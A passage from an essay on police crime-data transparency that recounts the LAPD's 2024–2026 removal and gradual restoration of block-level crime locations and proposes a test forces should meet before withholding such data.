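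*A Neural Approach to Spatio-Temporal Data Release with User-Level Differential Privacy* (2022) suggests a practical way to judge how much accuracy is lost when noise is added to protect privacy. It measures how far the noise changes the apparent distance to the nearest hot spot, and whether that place is as busy as it looks. The paper is about releasing location data in general, but a police force could run the same check on its crime map before publishing.

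### Access for auditors only

Some records are too sensitive to publish in any useful form. An auditor checking whether officers followed the forecast needs each patrol car's movements, and one measuring the error in blurred locations needs the original locations. A force can let vetted people examine these records on its own computers, log what they open, and check that their published results do not identify anyone.

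Someone has to choose the auditors, and if the police force does, it can pick friendly ones. A local reporter checking a claim by the mayor may not qualify, and access can be slow. An outside body could choose the auditors, set deadlines and guarantee their right to publish criticism. Even then, residents would have to trust conclusions they could not check, so audits work best as an addition to public data.

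### The missing locations in Los Angeles

For years Los Angeles published the locations of crimes only to the nearest hundred block. The City of Los Angeles' *Crime Data from 2020 to 2024* says this was meant to protect privacy. On 7 March 2024 the police began moving to a new records system that met the FBI's reporting standard. By June the department had stopped posting crime statistics on its website, though it still gave them to city officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crime stats disappear from public view amid LAPD records system overhaul* (2024). The LAPD (2024) announced in August that it had resumed posting them.

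The detailed data got worse. The old feed listed about 200 incidents a day in 2024, but in early 2025 SpotCrime found days with fewer than ten, because the feed included only crimes entered in the old system. The file meant to replace it had not been updated since October and did not give the block where each incident happened. The department's online crime map also stopped working.

SpotCrime had a commercial interest in complaining, but independent reporting supports its main points. LAist's *Despite public records requests and a lawsuit, LAPD still hasn't released crime map data* (March 2026) confirmed that block-level locations had disappeared in early 2025. SpotCrime, LAist and RAND had all requested the missing data without getting it, and SpotCrime had sued.

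The department gave different reasons at different times. In August 2025 it told SpotCrime that the data were not "user-ready" and needed more processing. SpotCrime replied that it had asked for raw data. In October the department refused LAist's request for crime, arrest and use-of-force records. LAist's *LAPD refuses to release crime map records* reported the department's argument that preliminary data could cause "misguided public policy discussions or unjustified public panic". The department cited an exemption in California law for cases where the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the interest in disclosure. David Loy of the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open records, said this argument would "destroy" the state's public records act. By March 2026 the department was again saying it had to repair and review the data.

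None of these reasons involves anyone using the data to commit a crime. Technical problems plausibly explain some of the delay, since other Californian departments also had trouble with the new system. But San Francisco switched at about the same time, and Roland Neil of RAND told LAist that he could look up the previous day's crimes there, to the nearest intersection.

Residents could no longer see which blocks had a problem, and SpotCrime could not send them useful alerts. LAist had wanted the records to check city officials' claims about crime in particular neighbourhoods. Neil said that about 5% of a city's blocks and intersections can account for half its crime, so researchers without block-level data could not study where crime was concentrated or what might reduce it.

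Burglars lost much less. Block-level records for 2020 to 2024 were already public, and they showed most of the lasting hot spots.

In June 2026 SpotCrime's *Take Action* (2026) asked its subscribers to demand the return of block-level locations. The LAPD had already started to restore them. It had published a file of that year's crimes in March, and by 5 April the file's catalogue entry listed the hundred block, latitude and longitude (LAPD, 2026). A separate file for 2024 and 2025 followed on 11 June, but the LAPD (2026) mentioned no locations in its description. On 18 August the department merged the two files, and it lists block locations for the combined file (LAPD, 2026). It is unclear whether every record from the missing period now has one. The LAPD says in its description that these locations improve analysis "while maintaining privacy protections", which would make it hard to argue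 later that they are too dangerous to publish.

### What a police force should show before withholding data

A general fear of misuse should not be enough to justify withholding police data. Illinois Lawyer Now (2025) describes a ruling against a city police department that had withheld records of officers' resignations and dismissals. The state's Public Access Counselor found that the department had not explained with detailed facts how and why disclosure would interfere with law enforcement. The same standard would work well for crime data.

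The force should first specify who would use the data. "Criminals" is too vague, because opportunistic offenders will not look the data up. The force should then say what the data would let that person do and estimate how much difference this would make. Finally, it should say what the person could already learn from older files, news reports or watching the street.

Suppose a police force wants to withhold block-level burglary reports. Their likely user is a crew that plans its burglaries and wants to guess which boxes police will patrol that night. If police visit each box once per shift for 15 minutes, avoiding the boxes would lower the crew's chance of meeting a patrol by about two percentage points. The crew could already find the lasting hot spots in last year's reports. The risk might justify delaying the new reports by a few weeks, but not removing the locations.

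Live patrol positions easily pass the same test for withholding, because thieves could not track patrols across a whole city by watching from a corner. Victims' exact addresses also pass, because a stalker or a dishonest salesman could use them and might have no other way to find out who had reported a crime. The Los Angeles police did not say who might misuse the data or how.

A force can also look at what has happened in places that already publish crime locations. Police Scotland refused a request for the coordinates, dates and times of offences in Aberdeen, Glasgow and Edinburgh. England and Wales have published approximate locations for individual crimes since 2011. If Police Scotland believes that offenders would exploit even approximate locations, it could ask the forces there whether any offenders have done so.
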